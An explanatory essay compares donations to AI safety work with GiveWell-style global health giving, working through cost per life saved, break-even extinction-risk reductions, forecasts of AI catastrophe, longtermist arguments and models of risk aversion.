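# Comparing AI safety donations with GiveWell-style global health giving

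## What GiveWell measures and what AI safety donors have instead

People in the effective altruism movement try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give away. Much of that money has gone to global health, where trials give a fair idea of what a donation does. Interest and funding have since shifted toward AI safety, which is research and advocacy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Many donors are open to both and have to decide whether their next $5,000 should go to bed nets or AI safety work.

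GiveWell, an American nonprofit, is the usual guide to global health giving. It looks for programs that save or improve lives cheaply, and it publishes its reasoning and spreadsheets. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million that year to programs it expects to save about 86,000 lives. It reserves the name "top charities" for four groups with especially strong evidence. They provide malaria nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements, and small cash payments to caregivers who bring babies in for vaccination.

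AI safety groups do more varied work. Some study how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, some test models for dangerous abilities, and some lobby governments. Most hope to lower existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential.

### From dollars to deaths averted

A net costs about $5 to buy and deliver, so people are often surprised that saving a life costs thousands. GiveWell (2021) explained the gap with a grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in Guinea. Take $4,500 of that grant:

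1. At about $4.50 each, the money delivers 1,001 nets.
2. Households use about 79% of the nets they receive, which leaves 795 in use.
3. Each net covers 1.8 people on average, so 1,431 people get protection.
4. Without nets, about 12 of those people would die each year, from all causes.
5. Going by the academic studies, nets cut that to about 11.4. Protection lasts 2.1 years, and 0.6 deaths a year over 2.1 years comes to about 1.3 deaths averted.
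6. Some other funders respond to the donation by moving their own money away from nets. Allowing for that brings 1.3 down to 1.0.

The figures are from 2020 and GiveWell has since replaced them, but the method still holds. A fuller version for Uganda, in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), puts the cost of getting one more child under five to sleep under a net at about $22. So $1 million covers about 45,000 children, and the core of the estimate is one multiplication:

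45,000 children × 2 years × 0.64% malaria deaths per year × 51% fewer deaths ≈ 294 deaths averted

That is about $3,400 per death averted. The final figure is about $5,000, mostly because GiveWell cuts the estimated benefit by 32% to account for money that other funders would have put into nets anyway.

GiveWell's inputs vary in quality. Its estimate of how well nets protect people comes from a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which nets cut malaria cases by 45%, adjusted for factors such as mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide. The death rate is less certain. GiveWell starts from a global database of causes of death and adds 0.75 indirect deaths for each death the database attributes to malaria, an adjustment it calls a highly uncertain best guess. Its middle range for Uganda's malaria death rate is 0.3% to 0.9% a year, so this input alone could change the final estimate by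 a factor of two or three. Nobody observes which children a donation saves, so the number of lives saved is a modeled estimate for global health giving as well as for AI safety.

GiveWell can check its past predictions against later data. In May 2026 it approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only 46 million additional ones, because the Global Fund, a large international health funder, would otherwise have bought some. Before approving the grant, staff compared their past predictions with a national survey. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reports that malaria infections had fallen by close to the predicted amount after earlier campaigns.

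The latest published costs per life saved, in GiveWell's impact estimates (updated November 2025), are averages over grants made from 2022 to 2024:

| Program | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $5,500 |
| Vaccination incentives | $4,500 |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |

A round $5,000 sits inside that range and keeps the arithmetic easy: the donor's next $5,000, given to nets, saves about one life.

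An average cost per life saved can mislead, though, because a donor controls only the marginal donation, the next dollar given. In GiveWell's own hypothetical, the first $1 million for nets in Nigeria goes where malaria is worst and saves lives at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves lives at $8,000 each. The program averages about $6,700 per life saved, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000.

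### Healthy years and multiples of a benchmark

Many health programs mainly relieve illness or disability. Health economists compare them with nets by counting disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. GiveWell uses a disability weight of 0.237 for untreated clubfoot in both feet, so about four years of living with the condition add up to one DALY.

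GiveWell also compares health with income. It uses its own unit, in which doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. Preventing a year of full disability counts as 2.3, preventing the death of a child aged one to four as 127, and preventing the death of a five-year-old as 134 (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell says it is not satisfied with these weights, which come from staff judgments, a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, and a survey of about 70 large donors.

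GiveWell then scores each grant as a multiple of a benchmark: the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only the recipient's increased consumption. The benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar. A "10x" program produces about 0.03 units per dollar, so $5,000 buys 150 units, which corresponds to saving one young child's life, plus a little reduced illness and higher later income. GiveWell's funding bar, the lowest score at which it will make a grant, has been 6x since May 2026, according to its page on its cost-effectiveness models. On the same page, GiveWell calls the numbers "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally.

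Other funders quote a price per healthy year. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) sets its health bar at $100 per year of healthy life. The Life You Can Save's *Impact Report 2025* gives the same figure, $100 per DALY, as the average for its recommended health charities. GiveWell's weights of 127 to 134 for a young child's life and 2.3 for a healthy year make that life equivalent to about 55 to 58 healthy years. At $100 a year, saving a young child's life costs $5,500 to $5,800, so "$100 per healthy year" and "$5,000 to $6,000 per life" are nearly the same claim. A plain count of the years a child loses would be somewhat higher than 55 to 58, because GiveWell gives early deaths less weight than the remaining years alone would justify.

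### The chain behind an AI safety donation

A matching estimate for AI safety would have to run like this:

money → research or advocacy → changed behavior by AI developers or governments → lower probability of catastrophe → people who would otherwise have died

AI safety donors have decent information on what their money buys directly, because budgets, staff numbers, papers and meetings can all be counted. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) looked at a British parliamentary group for future generations that spent roughly $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020 and had signed up 75 parliamentarians. That is very cheap by nonprofit standards, but the group also said it had "not yet caused any actual changes to UK government policy".

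Changed behavior is much harder to measure. Sempere read the congressional testimony of staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and found it thoughtful but could not tell whether it had affected policy. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) describes a more recent exercise that forecast a concrete outcome for each of 18 public AI safety funding proposals at three donation sizes, including zero. For ControlAI, an advocacy group, the outcome was sitting parliamentarians signing a public campaign statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting AI models, it was a leading developer or a government institute documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation.

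This is about the right kind of question, since a donor wants to know how much the forecasts differ with and without the money. But real influence can go undocumented. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* notes that many developers and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, and that the obstacle is getting them to say so in public. It adds that official bodies rarely give outside think tanks formal credit.

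AI safety donors have nothing like a trial to show how much changed behavior lowers the probability of catastrophe, because human extinction has no track record to count and no control group. Estimates of this step come from judgment and argument. This step matters most in the comparison because it corresponds to the step from nets in use to deaths averted, for which GiveWell has randomized trials.

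The number of people affected is again easy to estimate. Counting only people alive now, it is about 8 billion. Whether to include future generations is an ethical question that data can't settle.

### Why nobody has built a GiveWell for AI safety

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), Trazzi asked the Effective Altruism Forum for public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. Even a rough estimate would do, such as a 0.01% to 0.1% cut in the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 for $10 million given to some group. That is 1 to 10 basis points, the field's usual unit (one basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point).

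Michael Dickens, who has built models of this kind, answered that no such evaluator exists. Anyone could write an estimate, but they would have to make up numbers for very uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree widely about those numbers, and changing them would radically change the result. Dickens still thinks people should make more of these estimates, because doing so forces them to put numbers on their beliefs.

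Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, added that the field changes too fast for estimates to stay accurate. A line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group with ties to one political party can lose most of its expected value after an election. By Zabel's account, one of the malaria studies behind GiveWell's work took eight years from start to publication. Zabel also pointed to disputed ethical questions, such as how to value people who do not exist yet. These disputes complicate comparisons between AI safety and GiveWell's charities, but they matter much less when ranking AI safety groups against one another.

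Austin, of the charity crowdfunding platform Manifund, put more weight on incentives. AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth, and few are both able to evaluate grants and willing to criticize colleagues in print. Large funders and advisers can show their analyses to their own donors and have little to gain from publishing them. One of those advisers, Longview Philanthropy, uses cost-effectiveness estimates in its private work. So part of the problem is that analyses go unpublished, which money or courage could fix, but neither would supply the inputs that Dickens says people have to invent.

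Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that any estimate that ignored the field's basic disagreements was doomed, and suggested making estimates conditional on a worldview. An evaluator would state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. Readers could see which disagreements most affected the answer, but they would still have to choose a worldview, and that choice may matter more than anything the evaluator calculates.

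### Attempts to evaluate individual groups

Dickens knew of only one earlier effort of this kind, Sempere's 2021 review. Sempere wanted to see how far quantified evaluation could go and reported that the review did not produce GiveWell-style estimates. Those would have required quantifying every remaining uncertainty and converting each group's impact into a common unit. The review also left out most AI alignment groups because another annual review already covered them.

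Its most instructive numbers concern the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which researches how to feed people after a disaster such as nuclear war. The alliance's own model gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar there does more good than an extra dollar spent on AI risk. Sempere put different inputs into the same kind of model and got about 50%, which illustrates Dickens's complaint.

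Lydia Nottingham spent about 20 hours on *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025), intending to estimate the cost-effectiveness of marginal donations, but produced an overview of the field instead. It divides groups into two categories. "Guarding" groups build checks, such as model tests and safety standards, that stop developers from releasing unsafe systems. "Robustness" groups work on making AI systems safe. Among the robustness groups, Nottingham listed 13 nonprofits relevant to superintelligent AI, found six that were publicly seeking donations, and was "pretty unsure" how to rank them. The overview helps donors who already have an opinion about which approach will work, but it doesn't show how much good $5,000 would do at any of the six.

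Only one of these efforts produced a ranking in output per dollar. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, chose video because its metrics were the easiest to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

Audience quality is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for someone with more influence. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys its point compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how much the evaluator agrees with the message. Costs include the creators' unpaid time. Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, whereas paying people the global average income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

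Trazzi, whose own videos were in the ranking, replied that the study had undercounted the viewing time of the short ones roughly tenfold and put their cost at $24,000 instead of $8,000. With those corrections, the score rose from 18 to 389. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but defended the cost figure, arguing that people won't work unpaid forever. One strength of the study is that an outsider could find the disputed cells and change them, as with GiveWell's spreadsheets. But a dispute over view counts and working hours, the best-measured part of the chain, changed the score more than twentyfold. The evidence on what viewers go on to do is mostly anecdotal. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

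Abramovitch hoped to extend the method to training programs, policy work and research. In April 2026 Austin said that Manifund had no further evaluations in the pipeline. The same month, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks 2026) announced a public database of AI safety funding opportunities, "Crunchbase meets GiveWell for AI safety", and $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

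## Estimating how much risk a donation must remove to match GiveWell

Nobody can measure how far a donation to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction, but anyone can work out how far it would have to. Start with people alive now. A donation of D dollars to GiveWell's top charities saves D / C lives, where C is the cost per life saved. If the same money lowers the probability of extinction by p, it saves p × N lives in expectation, where N is the number of people alive. "In expectation" means averaging over every way things could turn out: the donation will almost certainly make no difference, and there is a tiny chance that it saves everyone. Setting the two equal gives the break-even risk reduction:

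p = D / (C × N)

At $5,000 per life and 8 billion people, C × N is $40 trillion, which gives:

| Donation | Lives saved by nets | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |
| $1 million | 200 | 1 in 40 million |
| $40 million | 8,000 | 1 in 1 million (a "microdoom") |
| $4 billion | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 (one basis point) |

Reducing risk by one in 40 million sounds like very little for $1 million. But at the same rate, $1 billion has to remove a quarter of a basis point of risk, and it is much less obvious that AI safety spending achieves that.

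Matching GiveWell is a far harder test than the one governments use. The economist Charles Jones values a life at $10 million, as the US government generally does when it sets safety rules (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). At that value, $1 million breaks even by removing 1 part in 80 billion. So AI safety donations could easily pass a government's cost-benefit test and still do less good per dollar than bed nets.

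### A $500 million example

In 2023, about $500 million would have doubled everything Open Philanthropy had ever given to AI safety groups. The same sum spent on nets would save about 100,000 lives, so AI safety breaks even if the doubling removes 0.125 basis points of extinction risk. One way to guess whether it would is to multiply four numbers:

- an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, arrives in our lifetime
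- a 5% chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe
- a 10% chance that the catastrophe kills everyone
- 1% of the problem solved by the money

The product is 0.4 basis points. That is 320,000 lives at about $1,560 each, roughly three times as good as GiveWell.

A threefold advantage for AI safety is a small margin when all four inputs are guesses. If AGI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 5%, the AI safety donation saves 64,000 lives, fewer than the same money would save through GiveWell. GiveWell also saves more lives if the AI safety donation solves less than about 0.3% of the problem. But if half of existential catastrophes kill everyone, instead of 10%, donating to AI safety saves 16 times as many lives as GiveWell. The original estimate is also too low in one respect, because it counts no deaths in the 90% of catastrophes that don't kill everyone, and some of those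 would surely kill many people.

### How likely AI is to kill everyone

The size of the risk matters even though the break-even rule doesn't include it, because safety work can remove only some share of the risk. One basis point is 2.6% of a 0.38% risk, but only 0.2% of a 5% risk.

The 0.38% comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on prediction questions) and 89 experts made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. Hazem (2026) reports in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and experts at 3%. Hazem also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%.

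All the tournament forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years, a much lower threshold than extinction. A catastrophe that only just meets this threshold would kill 800 million people, so removing one basis point of that risk is worth $400 million at GiveWell's prices, a tenth of the figure for extinction.

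People who work on existential risk are more pessimistic. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Most of them chose this work because they already thought the risk was high. Several thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction.

### How much of the risk money can remove

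Even a donor who accepts a fairly high risk can doubt that money will reduce it. Grant a 6% chance that AI kills everyone, and grant that some interventions would cut that by a tenth. Suppose people have a 10% chance of identifying such an intervention and a 10% chance of carrying it out:

8 billion × 6% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 480,000 lives

At $5,000 per life, that justifies spending $2.4 billion. A skeptic will say that the last two numbers are far too high. Engineering ideas rarely work the first time, commercial pressure makes slowing AI down very hard, and a solution may need the cooperation of every major government and developer. Extra work also changes nothing in the many possible futures where the problem never arises or is already too late to fix. If both numbers are 1%, the total falls to 4,800 lives, which justifies only $24 million.

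A defender can reply that this requires too much. Agreement among a few governments and companies might be enough, and developers may get several chances to correct mistakes if AI improves gradually. It is also easy to count the same difficulty twice, once in finding a solution and again in carrying it out. These are fair objections to the 1% figure, but they aren't enough to show that 10% is right.

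The large funder Open Philanthropy has also made an estimate. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra described an attempt to value the "last dollar", the least effective one that a funder focused on the long-term future would spend. The estimate was about $200 trillion per world saved, which is $20 billion per basis point, or $25,000 for each person alive now, five times GiveWell's cost. It came from research into faster responses to new pathogens, though people sometimes quote it as the price of AI safety. Cotra treated it as a conservative lower bound on what money could achieve and thought that AI work did better.

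*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of $16 to $12,000 per life saved in the present generation for AI safety, compared with $900 to $7,000 for GiveWell at the time. The AI safety range rests on unpublished results, but the paper's published figures allow a rough check. They imply that one more dollar of AI safety research, after the first $3 billion, preserves between 8 and 5,000 quadrillionths of humanity's long-term potential. If losing that potential means extinction, a dollar must preserve 25 quadrillionths to match GiveWell, so AI safety does better across most of the range but not at the bottom. The paper is mainly about preparing for a collapse of the electricity supply, and it includes no test of which inputs the AI figure depends on.

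Other estimates value a worker's time. One model assumes that growing the AI safety workforce from 350 people to 10,000 would remove ten percentage points of risk. Divided evenly, that is about 10 microdooms, or 80,000 lives, per extra career. A version with diminishing returns assumes that 100,000 people could remove 20 points, which puts the next career at 49 microdooms. Both models assume an initial risk above 20%, and their results depend almost entirely on the assumed ten- or twenty-point reduction.

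*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, shows how widely estimates can differ even when none of the assumptions are absurd. Its low estimate assumes that 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance, over 20 years, of cutting the risk by 1%. That works out at about 40 years of life saved per year of work, or one person's remaining life. Donating £3,000 would do slightly better. The median estimate assumes that 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5% within five years, which works out at a million years of life saved per year of work. A donor would have to give £62.5 million a year to match that. The two results differ by a factor of 25,000.

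### A calculator for AI safety careers

Hazem, a freshman at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to know how much an early-career AI safety researcher would have to give GiveWell to do the same good by donating. Hazem's answer was $5.1 million a year, on assumptions chosen to be skeptical:

1. The researcher graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives. Junior researchers produce less, so this counts as 1.7 full researcher-years, out of about 15,000 for the whole field.
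2. Each doubling of the field's total research removes 5% of the risk.
3. Only 30% of the researcher's contribution is additional, because someone else might have filled the job.
4. The risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%, and 90 billion people are at stake, most of them not yet born.

These inputs reproduce Hazem's total if the field goes through about three doublings, removing 15% of the risk, and every researcher-year gets an equal share of the credit:

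1.7 / 15,000 × 15% × 0.75% × 30% × 90 billion ≈ 3,400 lives

At the calculator's $4,000 per life, that is $13.6 million, or about $3.8 million a year over 3.6 years. The calculator's annual figure is higher because it also marks down the value of GiveWell donations.

Equal credit is a problem because the next researcher probably adds less than the average one. A commenter on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022), an earlier estimate of this kind, pointed out that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. With 5% per doubling, the last 1.7 researcher-years remove about half as much risk as they would under equal credit.

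A bigger error in the other direction concerns the 0.75%, which Hazem attributed to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group wrote that its published estimate was 25%, and that a January 2026 AGI forecast Hazem had also cited did not exist. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, added a correction and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. Using 25% multiplies the result by 33, to roughly $170 million a year. The 5% per doubling affects the result just as much and has even less support, since it comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%.

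To apply these career estimates to a donation, a donor needs to know how much an additional researcher-year costs, including management and computing, and whether the donation really adds one. Hazem's 30% accounts for the possibility that someone else would have taken the job, whereas a donor needs to consider whether another funder would have paid for it. Suppose for illustration that a researcher-year costs $200,000, that the 30% also applies to money, and that only people alive now count. The 3.6 years then cost $720,000 and, at the margin, save about 147 lives. That is $4,900 per life, almost exactly GiveWell's figure. The cost per life falls to about $150 with a 25% risk and rises to about $9,700 with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

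Most of these estimates count only people alive now, or mostly do, so they can sit side by side:

| Estimate | Date | What it values | Result | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, in Wiblin and Harris | January 2021 | Faster responses to new pathogens | $25,000 per life | Stands in for AI only as a lower bound |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | September 2021 | AI safety research after the first $3 billion | $16 to $12,000 per life | Effect of more research on risk |
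| Microdoom models | 2023 | One more career | 80,000 to 390,000 lives | Risk removed by a far larger workforce |
| *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* | April 2026 | One researcher-year | 1 to 25,000 lives | The field's chance of success |
| Hazem, without future people | April 2026 | A 3.6-year early career | About 300 lives, or 150 at the margin | 5% of risk removed per doubling |

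### Short timelines and the ages of the people saved

Hazem's calculator also discounts the GiveWell side, on the grounds that AGI might arrive soon and change what a saved life is worth. It uses three scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Value kept by a GiveWell donation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI goes well and ends global poverty | 28.5% | 10% | 2.9% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.2% | 3% | 0.0% |
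| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |

In total, a global health donation keeps about 74% of its value. In the first AGI scenario, the child would have survived anyway because AI soon solves malaria. In the second, a child saved at age two dies at about four, gaining two years of life instead of 58. This discount raises the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to about $6,700 and lowers the amount of risk that $1 million of AI safety spending must remove to 1 part in 54 million. Correcting the risk from 0.75% to 25% hardly changes the 74%, because the donation loses nearly all its value in both AGI scenarios.

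The argument works best for money that reaches people shortly before AGI arrives and is weak for donations made years earlier. A cure that comes in 2033 can't help a child who would die of malaria next year. If a donation saves that child and AGI goes well, the child lives to enjoy the benefits, so saving the child is worth more than usual. Hazem also admits that the 10% in the first row is a made-up number.

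Accounting for age favors GiveWell, because nets mostly save young children, whereas extinction would kill people of every age. *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* gives the typical person alive today about 42.7 more years, compared with Hazem's 58 for a young child. If a donor counts years of life instead of lives, a $1 million AI safety donation must therefore remove about a third more risk to match GiveWell, or 1 part in 29 million instead of the 1 in 40 million from the simple rule. This correction and the timeline discount nearly cancel out, and both are tiny compared with the disagreement over how much risk a dollar removes.

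### Counting future people

The calculation so far counts only the 8 billion people extinction would kill. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and a donor who cares about them gets a very different answer. Hazem cautiously estimates their number. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, the expected future is 50 generations, or 165 billion people. Hazem halves that because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, then adds the people alive now to get about 90 billion.

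This makes AI safety look 11 times better. One basis point is now worth $45 billion, so $1 million has to remove only a 1-in-450-million risk to match GiveWell. Cotra's last dollar would also be more cost-effective than GiveWell, even at five times GiveWell's cost per present life saved.

Longtermism, the view that effects on people far in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now, usually involves much larger numbers. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, considers futures in which humanity settles the galaxy, with perhaps 10^36 people in all. Even if such a future has only a one-in-a-trillion chance, the expected number of people is 10^24. Almost any reduction in extinction risk then does more good than anything GiveWell can fund. The argument assumes that failing to bring happy people into existence is a serious loss, and that expected value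 is the right guide even when the probabilities are tiny. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions. A donor who accepts both should probably not be comparing AI safety with GiveWell. Dickens said in a comment on Hazem's post that it is more useful to compare AI safety with other ways of protecting the long-term future.

The philosopher David Thorstad has an objection that grants both premises. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If it survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one. Now suppose that safety work removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of survival goes up by f × r, so the gain is:

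f × r × 1/r = f centuries

Because r cancels, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future survivors can expect is shorter in proportion. This is a problem for longtermists who argue that AI safety is urgent because the world is so dangerous.

Hazem's estimate of the number of people at stake depends heavily on the background risk. At 2% per generation, the estimate is 90 billion. At 20%, it falls to 16 billion, only twice the number alive today, and at 0.1% it rises to about 1.7 trillion.

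Longtermists usually reply that the risk won't stay constant. They think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and that if it survives, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there, perhaps because well-designed AI will help prevent other disasters. If so, r no longer cancels and the estimates become enormous again. But this requires a steep and lasting fall in risk, and new technologies might instead keep creating new ways to destroy the world, with AI only one in a long series.

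## Adjusting for risk aversion, weak evidence and possible harm

By the break-even rule, a 1-in-40-million chance of saving everyone is exactly as good as saving 200 people for certain. Many donors don't want to make that trade because they dislike long shots, distrust the estimates, or think AI safety work could do harm. People often conflate these objections, but each needs its own reply. For example, a donor who dislikes long shots can believe every number in an estimate and still choose bed nets, while one who distrusts the estimates may accept long shots but doubt that this one is as good as estimated.

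### A model that counts failures

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, published a model in November 2023 that compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk projects in DALYs averted per $1,000. Users enter a range for each input instead of a single number, and the model runs 150,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. In each simulation a project can succeed, do nothing or backfire, so the results show how often it does nothing, which an average alone would not show.

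According to a comment on Hazem's post, the default for a small project on AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) is a 96.4% chance of no effect. Any effect has a 70% chance of being good. These figures give the project about a 2.5% chance of lowering the risk and a 1.1% chance of raising it.

One user ran the defaults soon after launch and posted the results. The AI project here is a "megaproject" costing $8 billion to $28 billion, with a 97.3% chance of no effect:

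| Program | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Range across risk attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 1 to 2 |
| GiveWell's funding bar | 21 | 16 to 21 |
| A good global health program | 39 | 31 to 39 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | −56 to 154 |

For a risk-neutral donor, the AI project does about seven times as much good as GiveWell's bar requires. But the project makes no difference in more than 99.6% of simulations, because changing the risk of a catastrophe matters only when it changes whether one happens. Under the most risk-averse weighting, the project is worse than doing nothing, whereas the GiveWell figure falls by only a quarter.

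The sevenfold advantage could be too low or too high. At 21 DALYs per $1,000, the model assumes a DALY costs $48, about half the $100 that Coefficient Giving uses, which favors GiveWell. But the AI figure counts people living up to a thousand years from now, and the user who posted the results described the existential risk inputs as placeholders. Rethink Priorities told users to put "very little trust" in the defaults because its staff couldn't agree on what they should be. One default seems reversed, since it makes the megaproject less likely than the small project to have any effect. If users extend the future beyond a thousand years, the value of reducing existential risk can switch between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of simulations.

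In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a successor that compares whole funds, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. It scores each fund under eight attitudes to risk and lets users discount effects in six future periods. But Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* still lists, among its uncertain assumptions, how much extinction risk a given program can remove.

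### Four ways to be risk averse

Suppose a donor can save 10 people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble saves 12 people in expectation, so a donor who maximizes expected value would take it, but many people wouldn't. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* tests several theories that could justify refusing the gamble.

Most of them involve difference-making risk aversion, which means preferring to make a small difference that is likely over a large one that is unlikely, even when the large one has the higher expected value. One formula ranks a donation's possible effects from worst to best, starts with the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight smaller than the chance of getting it. Suppose a donor would choose a chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving 10 for certain only if that chance were at least 3%. That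 donor treats a 3% chance as if it were 1%. On a simple curve with this property, a 1% chance counts as about 0.24%, so a 1% chance of saving 1,200 lives scores 2.8 and the donor prefers to save 10 for certain.

A donor this cautious should fund none of the existential risk projects that Rethink Priorities considered. This level of caution isn't extreme. In an informal Twitter poll, about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than a 5% chance. The break-even rule changes a lot because the curve reduces tiny probabilities the most. For this donor, $1 million of AI safety work has to remove about 1 part in 600,000 of extinction risk to match nets, roughly 65 times as much as before.

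A different formula looks at the size of each outcome instead of its rank, and gives harms extra weight in proportion to how bad they are. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of saving 10 people and a 40% chance of killing 10. Its expected value is 2 lives. If the harm gets double weight, the weighted average is:

(0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 × 10) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2) ≈ −1.4

Under both formulas, even slight risk aversion made the riskier existential risk projects worse than doing nothing. Safer projects, which had a better chance of having an effect and less chance of backfiring, were still better than doing nothing under slight risk aversion, but not under moderate risk aversion.

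Under these two theories, a donor gets credit only if the donation prevents a catastrophe. That may be too strict, since nobody will ever know which dollar prevented one. A less strict theory gives credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe, but puts extra weight on pessimistic estimates of the reduction. Suppose one plausible model has a donation saving 30 lives in expectation and another has it causing 10 deaths. Weighting the models equally gives an average of 10 lives saved, while giving the pessimistic model three quarters of the weight brings the average to zero.

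In a companion report, the same team applied these theories to $100 million projects and counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. Projects with a 90% chance of having an effect, and a 90% chance that the effect was good, still did well under the gentler theory. But at the higher level of caution, only two plausible projects beat malaria nets, and both removed at least 3.2 basis points of risk per $1 billion on average, about 13 times the simple break-even rate.

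Donors can also be risk averse about the state of the world, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. This usually favors AI safety, because extinction is one of those outcomes. If the world has a 99% chance of surviving, applying the same curve to the world's prospects makes each bit of risk reduction about 30% more valuable. The same degree of risk aversion can therefore raise the bar for AI safety 65-fold if donors apply it to their own impact, or lower it slightly if they apply it to the world.

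Global health donors face the same choice on a smaller scale. Rethink Priorities also modeled lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries, assuming about a 24% chance of success. The lobbying matched malaria nets in expected value, but its value relative to nets fell by at least half under low to moderate difference-making risk aversion.

### Whose risk matters

The philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas object that caring about the difference you make isn't the same as caring about how the world goes. In a version of their argument, 10 people survive a disaster without help if a coin lands heads, and nobody does if it lands tails. Program A saves 10 more people either way. Program B saves nobody extra on heads and 21 more people on tails.

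| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Total survivors with A | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors with B | 10 | 21 |

Option A gives even odds of 10 or 20 survivors, and option B gives even odds of 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about how many people survive should choose B. But a donor with enough difference-making risk aversion chooses A, because A is sure to achieve something.

This is a strong argument against difference-making risk aversion as a form of pure benevolence. It doesn't show that choosing nets over AI safety is a mistake, since that choice probably isn't structured like the coin example. Defenders of difference-making risk aversion can also argue that actually causing some good matters morally, or that donors know far more about their own effects than about the total state of the world. Rethink Priorities found no decisive argument for any one theory and decided to use risk-averse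 theories alongside expected value.

Another reply is that a bet that looks reckless for one donor is fairly ordinary when many donors make similar, independent bets. If 1,000 donors each save 10 people for certain, they save 10,000. If they each take an independent 1% chance of saving 1,200, they save 12,000 on average and are almost certain to save somebody, though they have about a one-in-three chance of saving fewer than 10,000.

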